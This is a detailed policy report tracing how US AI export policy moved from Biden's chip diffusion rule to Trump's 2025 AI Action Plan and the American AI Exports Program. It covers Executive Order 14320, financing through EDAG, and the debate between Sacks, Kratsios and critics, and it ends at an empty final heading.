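# How America's AI Action Plan Led to the American AI Exports Program

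## From limiting AI exports to promoting them, January to July 2025

The American AI Exports Program, run by the US Department of Commerce, helps American companies sell complete packages of artificial intelligence (AI) technology to foreign buyers. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its national AI strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Six months earlier, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the department had issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy.

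A complete package covers the whole AI technology stack, from chips, data centres and cloud services at the bottom to models and applications at the top. Nvidia designs most of the chips, companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power from their data centres, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make the models. The US government's main power over the stack comes from export controls on chips. Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Well before 2025, BIS required licences to export the best AI chips to more than 40 countries, including the Gulf states, largely because it feared they would end up in China.

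Two White House officials led AI policy in 2025. David Sacks was the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates technology policy across agencies. Dean Ball, a former OSTP adviser, explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the office controls no budget and has no formal power over any department, so it works mostly by persuasion.

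### The AI Diffusion Framework

Biden's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. BIS also put controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which no government rule had done before, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

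How hard it was to get a licence depended on the buyer's country. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarised the three tiers: 18 close allies had unrestricted access, most other countries could have limited shipments, and countries such as China and Russia could have none. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* put the middle tier at roughly 150 countries.

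BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, so that a country could not get round its limit by buying fewer but faster chips. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a data centre operator that met standards on ownership, cybersecurity, staff and supply chain could become a "validated end user" with its own allowance, which did not count against the host country's cap. Anthropic (2025) noted in a submission to OSTP that orders below the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, could also go to a middle-tier country without review. A middle-tier government could therefore still have had a large data centre on its soil if an approved company owned the chips, but it could not count on buying a large number for itself.

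Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft all opposed the rule. Microsoft's blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (27 February 2025) made the most detailed public case against it, which was narrower than the general complaint about stifled innovation. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on who could use them. It objected to the middle tier and its caps, which covered Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, among others. The company argued that customers in those countries would look to China if they doubted that they could buy more computing power later.

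That last step was the weak one, at least for hardware. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia in May 2025, involved 3,000 chips. Chinese factories could not yet meet demand at home. The diplomatic complaint has better support, though much of it comes from interested parties. A week after announcing a $700 million expansion in Poland, Microsoft reported that the country's leaders were asking why they had been placed in the second tier. Ball is a more useful witness because he thinks some kind of worldwide licensing rule would be good for American industry, yet he told Statecraft that this one grouped countries in strange ways that offended people.

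### Commissioning and drafting the plan

Trump ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, in Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan for sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's executive order on AI and identify what hindered that goal. It did not mention exports. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the plan was published the next day.

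In February, OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. The White House (2025) announced that OSTP had received more than 10,000 comments by the 15 March deadline. Many dealt with export policy, on which the AI companies disagreed.

Under the heading "Exporting Democratic AI", OpenAI (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers but opening the top one to any country that committed itself to deploying AI on democratic principles. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China, and national caps on computing power would end. OpenAI also asked the government to treat the whole world, except China and its few allies, as the total market, work out which countries would prefer to build on American technology, and sign up as many of them as possible. American diplomats would coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips.

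In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic asked for tighter controls. It proposed lowering the 1,700-chip threshold, because smugglers could stay under it by placing small orders, and giving BIS more money for enforcement. It also proposed requiring any country at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would agree to align its export controls with those of the United States and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, openly supported keeping and strengthening the diffusion rule.

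OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over how to treat a country with no record either way on chip diversion. OpenAI would have let it buy freely until chips went missing, while Anthropic wanted the checks first because nobody can recall a chip that has already reached China. Both companies and Microsoft accepted that chip exports should carry security conditions, and Just Security's round-up of the submissions found that most submitters wanted a stronger BIS. According to the same round-up, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a case closer to the later programme. It warned that the United States was losing Africa to China as an AI partner because it had offered only vague commitments while China acted.

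It is hard to trace which of this reached the plan. Ball was its main author below Kratsios and Sacks, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography, *Dean Woodley Ball*, calls him the "primary staff drafter". He told Statecraft that OSTP had the lead from the administration's first days and that he "held the pen" for most of the process. He found some of the public comments extremely useful, but the example he gave was about electricity for data centres, not exports. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), recorded a week after the plan was published, Kratsios traced the export idea to his attempts during Trump's first term to persuade other governments not to buy Huawei equipment.

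Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He had done most of the research before he arrived, and he estimated that the draft was about 75% like the final text by the end of that month. Getting agencies to agree took another two and a half months. To reduce the risk of leaks and delays, Ball sent each agency only the recommendations that affected it, so 20 to 40 small negotiations ran in parallel. The agencies saw the full text only at the very end. Most of the plan was therefore written before the events of May, but Ball did not say which parts changed afterwards, and the export recommendations may have been among them.

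### May 2025: the end of the rule and the Gulf deals

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule. Its release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the bureau had not said when it would come or what it would contain.

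The older licence requirements for more than 40 countries stayed in force, but the United States dropped its attempt to set terms for everyone else. BIS also issued new warnings the same day, including one that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American export law.

Trump was in the Gulf that week. On 13 May he announced $600 billion of commitments from Saudi Arabia, including large purchases of American chips. Two days later he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of extending the American "tech stack"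 to a strategic partner, language that the July plan also used.

The release did not include the number of chips. Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. G42's share alone would provide three or four times the computing power that the whole country could have bought under the Biden rule. For each facility G42 built in the UAE, it would also have to build a matching one in the United States.

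*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares the main Gulf projects, including an older one, Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, which shows what the Biden administration expected in return for chips.

| Project | Announced size | Who runs it | Security terms beyond ordinary export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE (2024) | $1.5 billion investment | Microsoft runs the cloud inside G42's data centres | Binding agreement between the companies, with a joint compliance committee and financial penalties; text unpublished |
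| Stargate UAE, first phase of the campus (2025) | 1 gigawatt, about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | OpenAI, Oracle and others run the AI systems; G42 owns the site | A framework between the two governments, details still under negotiation in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia (2025) | More than $5 billion | Amazon runs the cloud | None announced |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia (2025) | 18,000 GB300 chips at first, 500 megawatts | Humain, a Saudi state-owned company | None announced |

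The last row is the most striking because a foreign state company both owns and operates the chips, and no security agreement had become public.

Lutnick said the Emirati agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion. One of the Reuters sources said a working group that had not yet been set up would settle the security requirements, and even the definition of an advanced chip. Both may have been true if the guarantees were commitments in principle, but nobody outside the talks could check them. Just Security said it was still unclear what say Washington would have over the use of the chips, who could access the data centres remotely, and what the penalties for a breach would be.

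Democrats in Congress attacked the deals within days. In a letter of 19 May to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Senate Democrats (2025) including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren called the promised foreign investment illusory and warned of an immediate threat to national security. They wrote that the deals, together with the end of the diffusion rule, were a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*, 2025). They also objected to sending data centres and jobs abroad. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, joined Warren in a letter against offshoring on 31 July (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio*, 2025). The administration itself had split, with the officials most worried about China doubting the scale and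 speed of the deals.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements implied. Commerce approved the first large sales to G42 and Humain only in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its annual share in the May draft. The delay gives some support to both sides, because the officials did hold back chips until they had conditions, but the May announcements came before those conditions existed.

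In the summer of 2025, a third country that wanted the same treatment had no programme to apply to. Washington had not published its requirements, no office took proposals, and there was no standard security agreement. The Gulf deals had come out of a presidential visit, and Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that the administration was making them before it had clear policy guidelines. It was also unclear how an American company outside the first group could get a place on the Abu Dhabi campus. A standing programme could publish its terms and take applications from anyone.

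Washington would also need something to bargain with outside the Gulf. It could set conditions in the Gulf because chip exports there already required a licence, but after the rescission, exports to much of the world would not. Washington would have to offer those buyers financing instead. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could pay for their data centres with oil wealth and even promise to invest in American ones. India, Brazil and Mexico have no sovereign funds on that scale, so buyers there would need a lender as well as a supplier.

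## What the plan's third pillar and the three executive orders of 23 July 2025 said

The standing programme that was missing in the summer of 2025 appears in the third of the three parts, or pillars, of *America's AI Action Plan*. Pillar I covers innovation, and Pillar II covers building data centres, chip factories and power supply at home. Pillar III, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", fills the last four of the plan's 23 pages. The law firm Davis Polk counted over 100 recommended actions in the plan, about 16 of them in Pillar III. Only one of those is about selling American AI abroad, while seven are about export controls.

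### The export recommendation

The section "Export American AI to Allies and Partners" has one paragraph and one bullet point. The paragraph says the United States should export five parts of the AI technology stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to "all countries willing to ...". The plan calls failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error", because those countries would then turn to America's rivals. It also presents exports as a way to keep allies from depending on an adversary's technology.

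America's AI Action Plan does not explain what joining the alliance would involve. Pillar III mentions an alliance twice more. The introduction proposes turning America's lead in data centres, computing hardware and models into an "enduring global alliance". Under a later recommendation, the State Department would produce a diplomatic strategy for an "AI global alliance", whose members would adopt export controls that complement the American ones. Together, the passages suggest that members would buy American technology and help keep it from China. But Pillar III does not make that help a condition of buying the technology, and it names no members.

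Under the bullet point, the Commerce Department would set up the programme and gather proposals from industry consortia, groups of companies that jointly offer a foreign buyer every layer of the stack. Commerce would select some of the consortia. Five bodies would then work with Commerce to help close the deals: the State Department, the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the Trade and Development Agency, and an interagency committee, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG). The deals would have to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

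Under the plan, companies would therefore submit proposals first, and the government would choose among them. OpenAI had instead suggested in its submission that the government itself work out which countries to sign up. The bullet point has no deadline or budget and does not define the security requirements.

### Export controls and the rest of Pillar III

Three of the other six headings would tighten export controls or spread them to more countries.

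The first of these, on enforcement, is mainly about smuggling. Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council would explore location verification, meaning features in advanced chips that confirm which country they are in. Commerce would also work with the intelligence agencies to find out where chips were leaking, and step up checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no officer. CSET thought help from the intelligence agencies could make up for some of the bureau's "notoriously slim budget" without a vote in Congress. The recommendation to explore location verification is mild compared with bills that members of both houses had introduced in May. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *America's AI Action Plan* points out that those bills would have made tracking technology compulsory.

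Under another heading, the plan asks Commerce to write new controls on the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted sales of the major systems, but not of many of these sub-systems. Arnold & Porter listed three rounds of rules, in October 2022, October 2023 and September 2024, that had concentrated on complete systems. It found little detail in the plan about what the new controls would cover.

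"Align Protection Measures Globally" has four recommended actions, more than any other heading on controls. The plan calls on allies to copy American controls and not "backfill", which means selling an adversary what American companies no longer can. For allies that backfill, it proposes two penalties. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington require a licence for goods made in other countries if they depend on American technology. Secondary tariffs punish a country for its trade with another country. These threats appear a page away from the plan's invitation to join America's AI alliance. The Biden administration had relied more on incentives. In 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, it worked with the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, and it exempted certain exports to countries with similar rules from American controls. The firm expected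 Trump's officials to keep that approach and add the threats.

CSET described the pillar as a two-pronged strategy of promoting exports to allies and limiting rivals' access. The question of how many advanced chips a country such as India or Poland could buy falls between those two aims. The diffusion rule was meant to settle that question, but no heading in Pillar III addresses it.

The remaining three headings have less to do with exports:

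- **International bodies.** The State and Commerce departments would use American influence in the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and standards organisations to oppose burdensome AI rules and Chinese influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance.
- **Testing.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, would test the most advanced American models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses.
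- **Biosecurity.** Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers.

### The two orders on domestic policy

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, one for each pillar.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), supported Pillar II. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four departments designates it. Trump told agencies to offer federal land to qualifying projects and speed up their environmental reviews. Commerce was to launch a financial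 support scheme that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. Trump also revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six months earlier.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), supports Pillar I's recommendation that the government buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Its first principle requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. Its second, neutrality, bars developers from building in partisan or ideological judgements, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The White House budget office had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance for agencies. Vendors could satisfy the neutrality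 principle by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give a model. The order covers only federal purchases, and the export order does not apply these principles to models sold abroad.

None of the three orders carried out the seven recommendations on export controls. Commerce did not strictly need an order to act on many of them, because it could use its own rules. Still, after the signing, export promotion had a deadline and a responsible official, while the controls remained recommendations.

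### Executive Order 14320

The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to "establish and implement" the American AI Exports Program. It required him to consult Rubio and Kratsios, and to issue a public call for proposals from industry-led consortia.

Companies would have no more than 90 days from the call to submit proposals, and Commerce would consider them as they arrived. Matthew Borman, an export control specialist writing in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), calculated that proposals could arrive as late as 19 January 2026, 180 days after the order. His figure assumes that Commerce issued the call within 90 days of the order, but that deadline applied to setting up the programme. The order set no date for the call or the final selection.

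Every proposal had to contain a full-stack export package with five layers:

1. Computer hardware for AI, data centre storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Data pipelines, the systems that collect data and prepare it for a model, and systems for labelling data.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Measures to keep the models and systems secure.
5. Applications for specific uses, such as health care, farming or software engineering.

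For the first layer, a consortium also had to describe how much of the equipment came from American factories. The order doesn't set a minimum, define an American package, or exclude foreign companies from a consortium.

*Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, suggested that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia might qualify, for example, if they built a data centre together in one country and sold access to models there for a particular set of applications. IAPS found the limit to particular applications odd, because companies do not usually build a data centre for a fixed list of uses. The order also leaves it unclear whether a consortium could later rent out the same computers for something else.

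A proposal also had to name the countries or regional blocs it targeted and explain in broad terms who would build, own and operate the data centres. The order would allow a foreign state company to own and operate the chips, as Humain was going to do in Saudi Arabia. The proposal had to list the federal incentives and support the consortium wanted, and comply with American export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies.

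Lutnick would evaluate the proposals in consultation with Rubio, Kratsios and the secretaries of defence and energy. The order gives no criteria for choosing between proposals that meet the requirements. A selected proposal would become a "priority AI export package", with priority access to federal financing.

Borman asked whether an approved package would still need an export licence, or whether the agencies' approval would be enough. The order's wording suggests that a licence would still be needed, since it requires compliance with export controls and waives none of them. IAPS considered faster licensing one of the most valuable things the programme could offer. A consortium could request it as a form of federal support, but the order does not guarantee it.

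### EDAG and the financing tools

Commerce would choose the packages, but the order put the State Department in charge of coordinating the money through EDAG. Congress had provided for the group in a 2019 law that Rubio co-sponsored as a senator. The U.S. Code's *Whole-of-government coordination and consultation to support United States economic and business interests* makes the Secretary of State the group's chair, with the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative as vice-chairs. The group's original task was much more modest, to draw up a joint plan for American programmes that give technical assistance and help other countries build their capacity to trade.

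Biden did not create the group until 21 June 2024, in the White House's *Memorandum on the Establishment of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group* (2024). Trump's order let OSTP and the Small Business Administration appoint members too. It also made Rubio responsible, in consultation with the group, for writing a single government strategy to promote American AI and standards, arranging diplomatic and financial help for the selected packages, identifying trade barriers, and encouraging partner countries to adopt regulations that suited American systems.

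Rubio led the group's first meeting on 15 July 2026, almost a year after the order gave it this job, according to The Tribune's *Rubio leads first meeting of Economic Diplomacy Action Group*. Until then, individual agencies could still lend or offer help, but the group was not meeting to coordinate them.

The order lists the financing tools by the laws that authorise them, and each law applies to a particular agency. The lending figures are from IAPS.

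| Agency | Tools listed in the order | Unused lending authority in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | Direct loans and loan guarantees | About $100 billion, under a $135 billion ceiling |
| Development Finance Corporation | Equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance and credit guarantees | $11 billion, under a $60 billion ceiling |
| Trade and Development Agency | Technical assistance and feasibility studies | None; it does not make loans |

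A consortium might use all three. The Trade and Development Agency could pay for a data centre's feasibility study, the Export-Import Bank could lend the buyer money for American equipment, and the DFC could take a stake in the project or insure it against political upheaval.

IAPS judged that even the full lending capacity of the bank and the DFC would not add much to the money already available to American technology companies. The loans might still persuade an exporter to change its plans slightly, for example by entering a poorer market. They could matter more to buyers outside the Gulf.

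The DFC is also limited in where it can work. Erin Murphy, another contributor to the CSIS collection, explained that the 2018 law behind it was designed for private projects in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where commercially viable deals are scarce. That group includes India but not Brazil or Mexico, which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income. The agency's legal authority was due for renewal in October 2025, and Murphy saw that as a chance for Congress to widen the list of countries and raise the spending cap.

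The export order created no fund and did not raise any agency's lending limit, because Trump could not do either by executive order. Members of EDAG were to use "available" tools as far as the law allowed, and the whole order was "subject to the availability of appropriations". That clause is standard and appears in the other two orders, but it mattered more here because financing was the main benefit on offer. "Priority" meant being considered ahead of others for money that Congress had already authorised. Under another standard clause, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a selected consortium could not rely on it to sue for a loan.

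### Where the order departed from the plan

The order kept the basic sequence of the plan's bullet point, from proposals to selection to federal help, but changed several terms.

| Point | Action Plan | Executive Order 14320 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Hardware, models, software, applications, standards | Hardware and cloud, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, applications |
| Buyers | "All countries willing to join America's AI alliance" | Countries or regional blocs that each consortium names |
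| Selection | Commerce | Commerce, in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and OSTP |
| Security | Deals meet requirements that the United States has approved | Each consortium includes its own measures and obeys existing export rules |
| Financing | Five bodies coordinate with Commerce | EDAG coordinates, with the Secretary of State in the chair |
| Timing | No deadline | 90 days to set up the programme; up to 90 days from the call to submit proposals |

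The order dropped standards as a layer of the package, though its opening section still calls for the worldwide adoption of American standards, and promoting them is one of Rubio's duties. The change was probably practical, since a technical standard is mostly something governments and industry bodies agree on, not a product a company can sell, like chips or a hospital application. The order also dropped software as a separate layer, though parts of it reappeared under cloud services and applications. Data pipelines and security measures were added as layers. Companies can supply both, and a foreign ministry or hospital would need them before it could use a model.

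The change on security could prove more important. Under the plan, deals would have to meet security requirements approved by the government. The order instead had each consortium propose its own measures for Commerce to judge, and it set no common standard. Lutnick could still include one in the call for proposals, but until he did, companies would not know how much protection against theft or diversion was enough.

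The order does not mention the alliance. Officials' other descriptions of the buyers that day were also loose. The White House promised packages to "friends and allies" in a release reported by MeriTalk, and offered them to "allies and partners worldwide" in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The order includes stronger relationships with allies as a goal, but it does not restrict the programme to allies. A consortium could name any country that existing export rules allowed it to supply.

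That made the programme easier to start, because Washington did not have to negotiate a membership agreement before the first sale. It also separated the sale from the commitments Pillar III called for from allies in return, since a consortium did not have to show that its target country had adopted American export controls or promised not to backfill. The order did not require the target country's government to apply, sign anything or consent to being named.

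## How Sacks and Kratsios argued for exporting the stack, and what critics answered

From May 2025, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios argued in speeches and interviews that the government should help American companies sell AI abroad. Sacks's main argument was about market share. Kratsios said that foreign ministries found American technology too hard to buy.

### Sacks and market share

Sacks spoke at an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May, the day BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters that he criticized the rule for restricting the spread of American technology "all over the world". He said it was originally meant to keep advanced chips from hostile countries, not to restrict friends and allies. He saw no risk "with a friend like Saudi Arabia" and thought people had misunderstood how chips get diverted.

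Sacks gave a fuller version of the argument on 10 June at a Washington conference run by Amazon's cloud business. Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025) reported that he accepted the need for some export controls, "but we also have to care about market share". He argued that technology companies win through diffusion and that the biggest ecosystem wins. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that if Huawei was everywhere in five years, with 80% of the market, "that means we lost". He said China was only three to six months behind the United States in AI.

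At the plan's launch on 23 July, which was partly a live podcast, Sacks shared the stage with his *All-In* co-hosts. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described a cheering audience of several hundred. According to the machine transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race*, Sacks said that the companies with the most developers on their platforms and the most apps in their app stores dominate their industries. He said the United States had to do the same by creating "the AI stack for the entire world".

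On this view, every country that builds on American chips adds developers who write software for them, and that software makes the chips more attractive to the next country. Sacks thought the diffusion rule had to be scrapped because customers whose chip purchases it capped could turn to China, as Microsoft had warned, and would then strengthen the Chinese ecosystem instead.

The 80% figure defined what would count as losing and was not a forecast. Huawei had only just begun to deploy AI chips outside China. The app store comparison also fits some layers of the stack better than others. Moving software from Nvidia's chips to another maker's can take a lot of work, but switching from one company's model to another's is often fairly easy, so a lead in models may not lock customers in for long.

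His remark about Saudi Arabia was weaker still, because a friendly government can lose technology without meaning to. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, warned that advanced chips in the Gulf would attract Chinese and Russian theft, and that the sales would be almost impossible to reverse. The article also doubted that Biden's approach had worked, since chip controls had not stopped Huawei's Ascend chips or the Chinese developer DeepSeek and might have encouraged them. It called Trump's policy high-risk and high-reward, and did not say which president was right.

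### Kratsios and the Huawei precedent

Kratsios explained his reasoning on 30 July at the think tank CSIS, in an interview with its AI researcher Gregory Allen. In Trump's first term, he had travelled the world asking ministers to "rip and replace" Huawei's telecoms equipment. The ministers would not buy Western equipment, though he believed it was better, and he blamed the United States for not putting together packages they could buy. Allen added that China sold ready-to-use systems, while the United States left customers to fit the pieces together themselves.

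Kratsios thought AI would be a more serious problem than telecoms because governments would put their data into models to run public services. He mentioned taxes, health records and permits for national park campsites. A country that ran those services on an adversary's model would depend on that adversary for much of its daily administration.

Kratsios also said that a technology chief at an American company compares several cloud providers, then models, then applications, and uses the competing offers to negotiate a better price, but that a technology minister does not do this every day. Many governments, he said, wanted AI for their people without knowing quite what they wanted it to do, so the United States should show them the uses and offer the whole stack ready-made.

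Some buyers would also need credit. The Export-Import Bank and the DFC had repeatedly financed aircraft and ports, but technology was not "in their DNA". Kratsios wanted them to learn to finance everything from chips to algorithms.

After the plan came out, he told a Senate subcommittee that exporting the stack was its most important part. According to MeriTalk, he argued that American chips should already be in place around the world by the time China could supply full chips of its own.

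Independent specialists agreed with much of this. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri called the full-stack packages overdue. He wrote that Huawei often beat Western rivals in 4G and 5G because it bundled equipment with finance, services and continuing support. His colleague Janet Egan gave another reason for the packages, one that Kratsios had not stressed. American companies had concentrated on ever more capable models and underinvested in the practical applications that many foreign buyers wanted most. A package that had to include applications might correct that. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, called the plan "an excellent blueprint" at the launch, but her company stood to gain from chip exports.

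The Huawei comparison has a weakness, which Kratsios partly acknowledged. He said America was better placed than in the late 2010s because it now had its own alternative to sell. If ministers had turned him down mainly because there was no American product, the lack of a package mattered less than he suggested. Chilukuri's account makes it likely that packaging and finance did matter, but neither man tried to separate their effect from that of the missing product.

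Sacks saw the main obstacle in Washington, and repealing the diffusion rule removed much of it. His argument gives little reason to create a programme, since companies that are free to sell can win market share themselves. Kratsios described an obstacle in the buyer's ministry that would remain after the repeal. His argument, unlike Sacks's, leads to packages and federal loans.

The two men's arguments also favour different customers. Sacks's argument favours those that add most to American market share, such as a giant data centre in the Gulf. It even extends to China, where every American chip sold is one that Huawei does not sell. Kratsios's main example is close to a tax office in a poor country, which would add almost nothing to market share. By May 2026 Kratsios sounded more like Sacks. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy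 Director* (2026), he defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption", at home and abroad.

### Why help companies that already had a queue of buyers?

Allen raised this objection with Kratsios, saying somebody could argue that the line for American AI was already "out the door and around the block".

A long queue counts against Sacks's argument, because it suggests that Huawei was not about to take most of the market. Kratsios had a better answer, since he was concerned about governments that had not joined the queue because they did not know what to order or could not pay for it. His point about timing also helps, because a country with no good Chinese offer in 2025 might have one a few years later.

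Later in the interview Allen raised a harder version of the objection. Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, could make only a limited number, so exports might compete with American data centres for supply. Kratsios replied that the shortage was over. The big American cloud companies had told him they had the chips they needed, and he expected more than enough for the next couple of years. If that changed, he said, the administration would act to keep American data centres supplied.

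That is weak evidence, because the cloud companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and their being well supplied does not mean that a ministry in Africa could get chips on time. Kratsios's reply to the objection holds as long as chips are plentiful. If they ran short, federal loans would mostly move them from one foreign buyer to another, and total American sales would hardly rise. A foreign government would also have reason to worry about its place in the queue, because Kratsios promised to put American data centres first.

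### Customers or partners

The best-known foreign criticism came on 29 July from Chatham House, a London think tank. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that the plan treated the rest of the world as a market to which either America or China would supply the whole AI stack. It warned that allies would become tied to American AI much as offices had to Microsoft's software. The plan seemed to assume that allies lacked the money, infrastructure and talent to build large AI systems of their own.

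That assumption had some support. Chatham House itself cited an estimate that the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres together might provide 2% of the world's AI computing power in 2027. The United States already had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Still, the EU, India, Canada and Brazil had begun trying to depend less on foreign technology.

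Some American specialists who liked the packages shared the worry. In the CNAS commentary, Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments were already anxious about relying on American cloud companies, fearing that Washington would use their digital dependence as leverage, as it had used trade. Geoff Gertz, also at CNAS, wrote that the administration's trade policy had raised doubts about whether the United States was a trusted partner.

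Kratsios addressed these fears on 5 August in Incheon, South Korea, at a meeting of ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he said the export packages should give each country "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". AI sovereignty means a country's control over the AI systems, data and infrastructure it depends on. He acknowledged that governments with sensitive data could not always use a closed model, and promised American support for open-weight models. He also named property rights, freedom and America's "endless lawsuits" as protections for foreign buyers. He told the ministers they could follow Europe into overregulation and be left behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal".

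Open-weight models support the promise most, because anyone can download one, adapt it and run it on their own servers. A health ministry could use one while keeping patient records in the country, and it would still have the model if the supplier left. Chatham House was surprised by the plan's support for such models and saw an opportunity for countries like the United Kingdom to build on them. But Caleb Withers wrote in the CNAS commentary that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use. The export order also did not require packages to include an open-weight model.

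Even with an open model, the ministry would need chips, and the US government would decide whether it could buy more. American courts might help a foreign buyer enforce a contract with an American company, but they would probably be much less help if the government stopped the next shipment on national security grounds.

Kratsios made another concession at the Senate hearing, where he described "modular" packages that would include technology companies from the customer's own country, according to MeriTalk. A local company could then be in charge of the applications or the data, for example.

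His promises on privacy and customisation were therefore believable, at least for a buyer that negotiated well, but his promise of sovereignty was not, if sovereignty includes the power to leave. At the Milken Institute event in 2026, Kratsios said the aim was to make countries in the Global South "actually reliant on the American tech stack". Egan had counted it as an advantage that full-stack packages would give countries less reason to build their own AI. Critics and supporters described the same dependence but disagreed about whether it was good.

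### Selling widely while tightening controls

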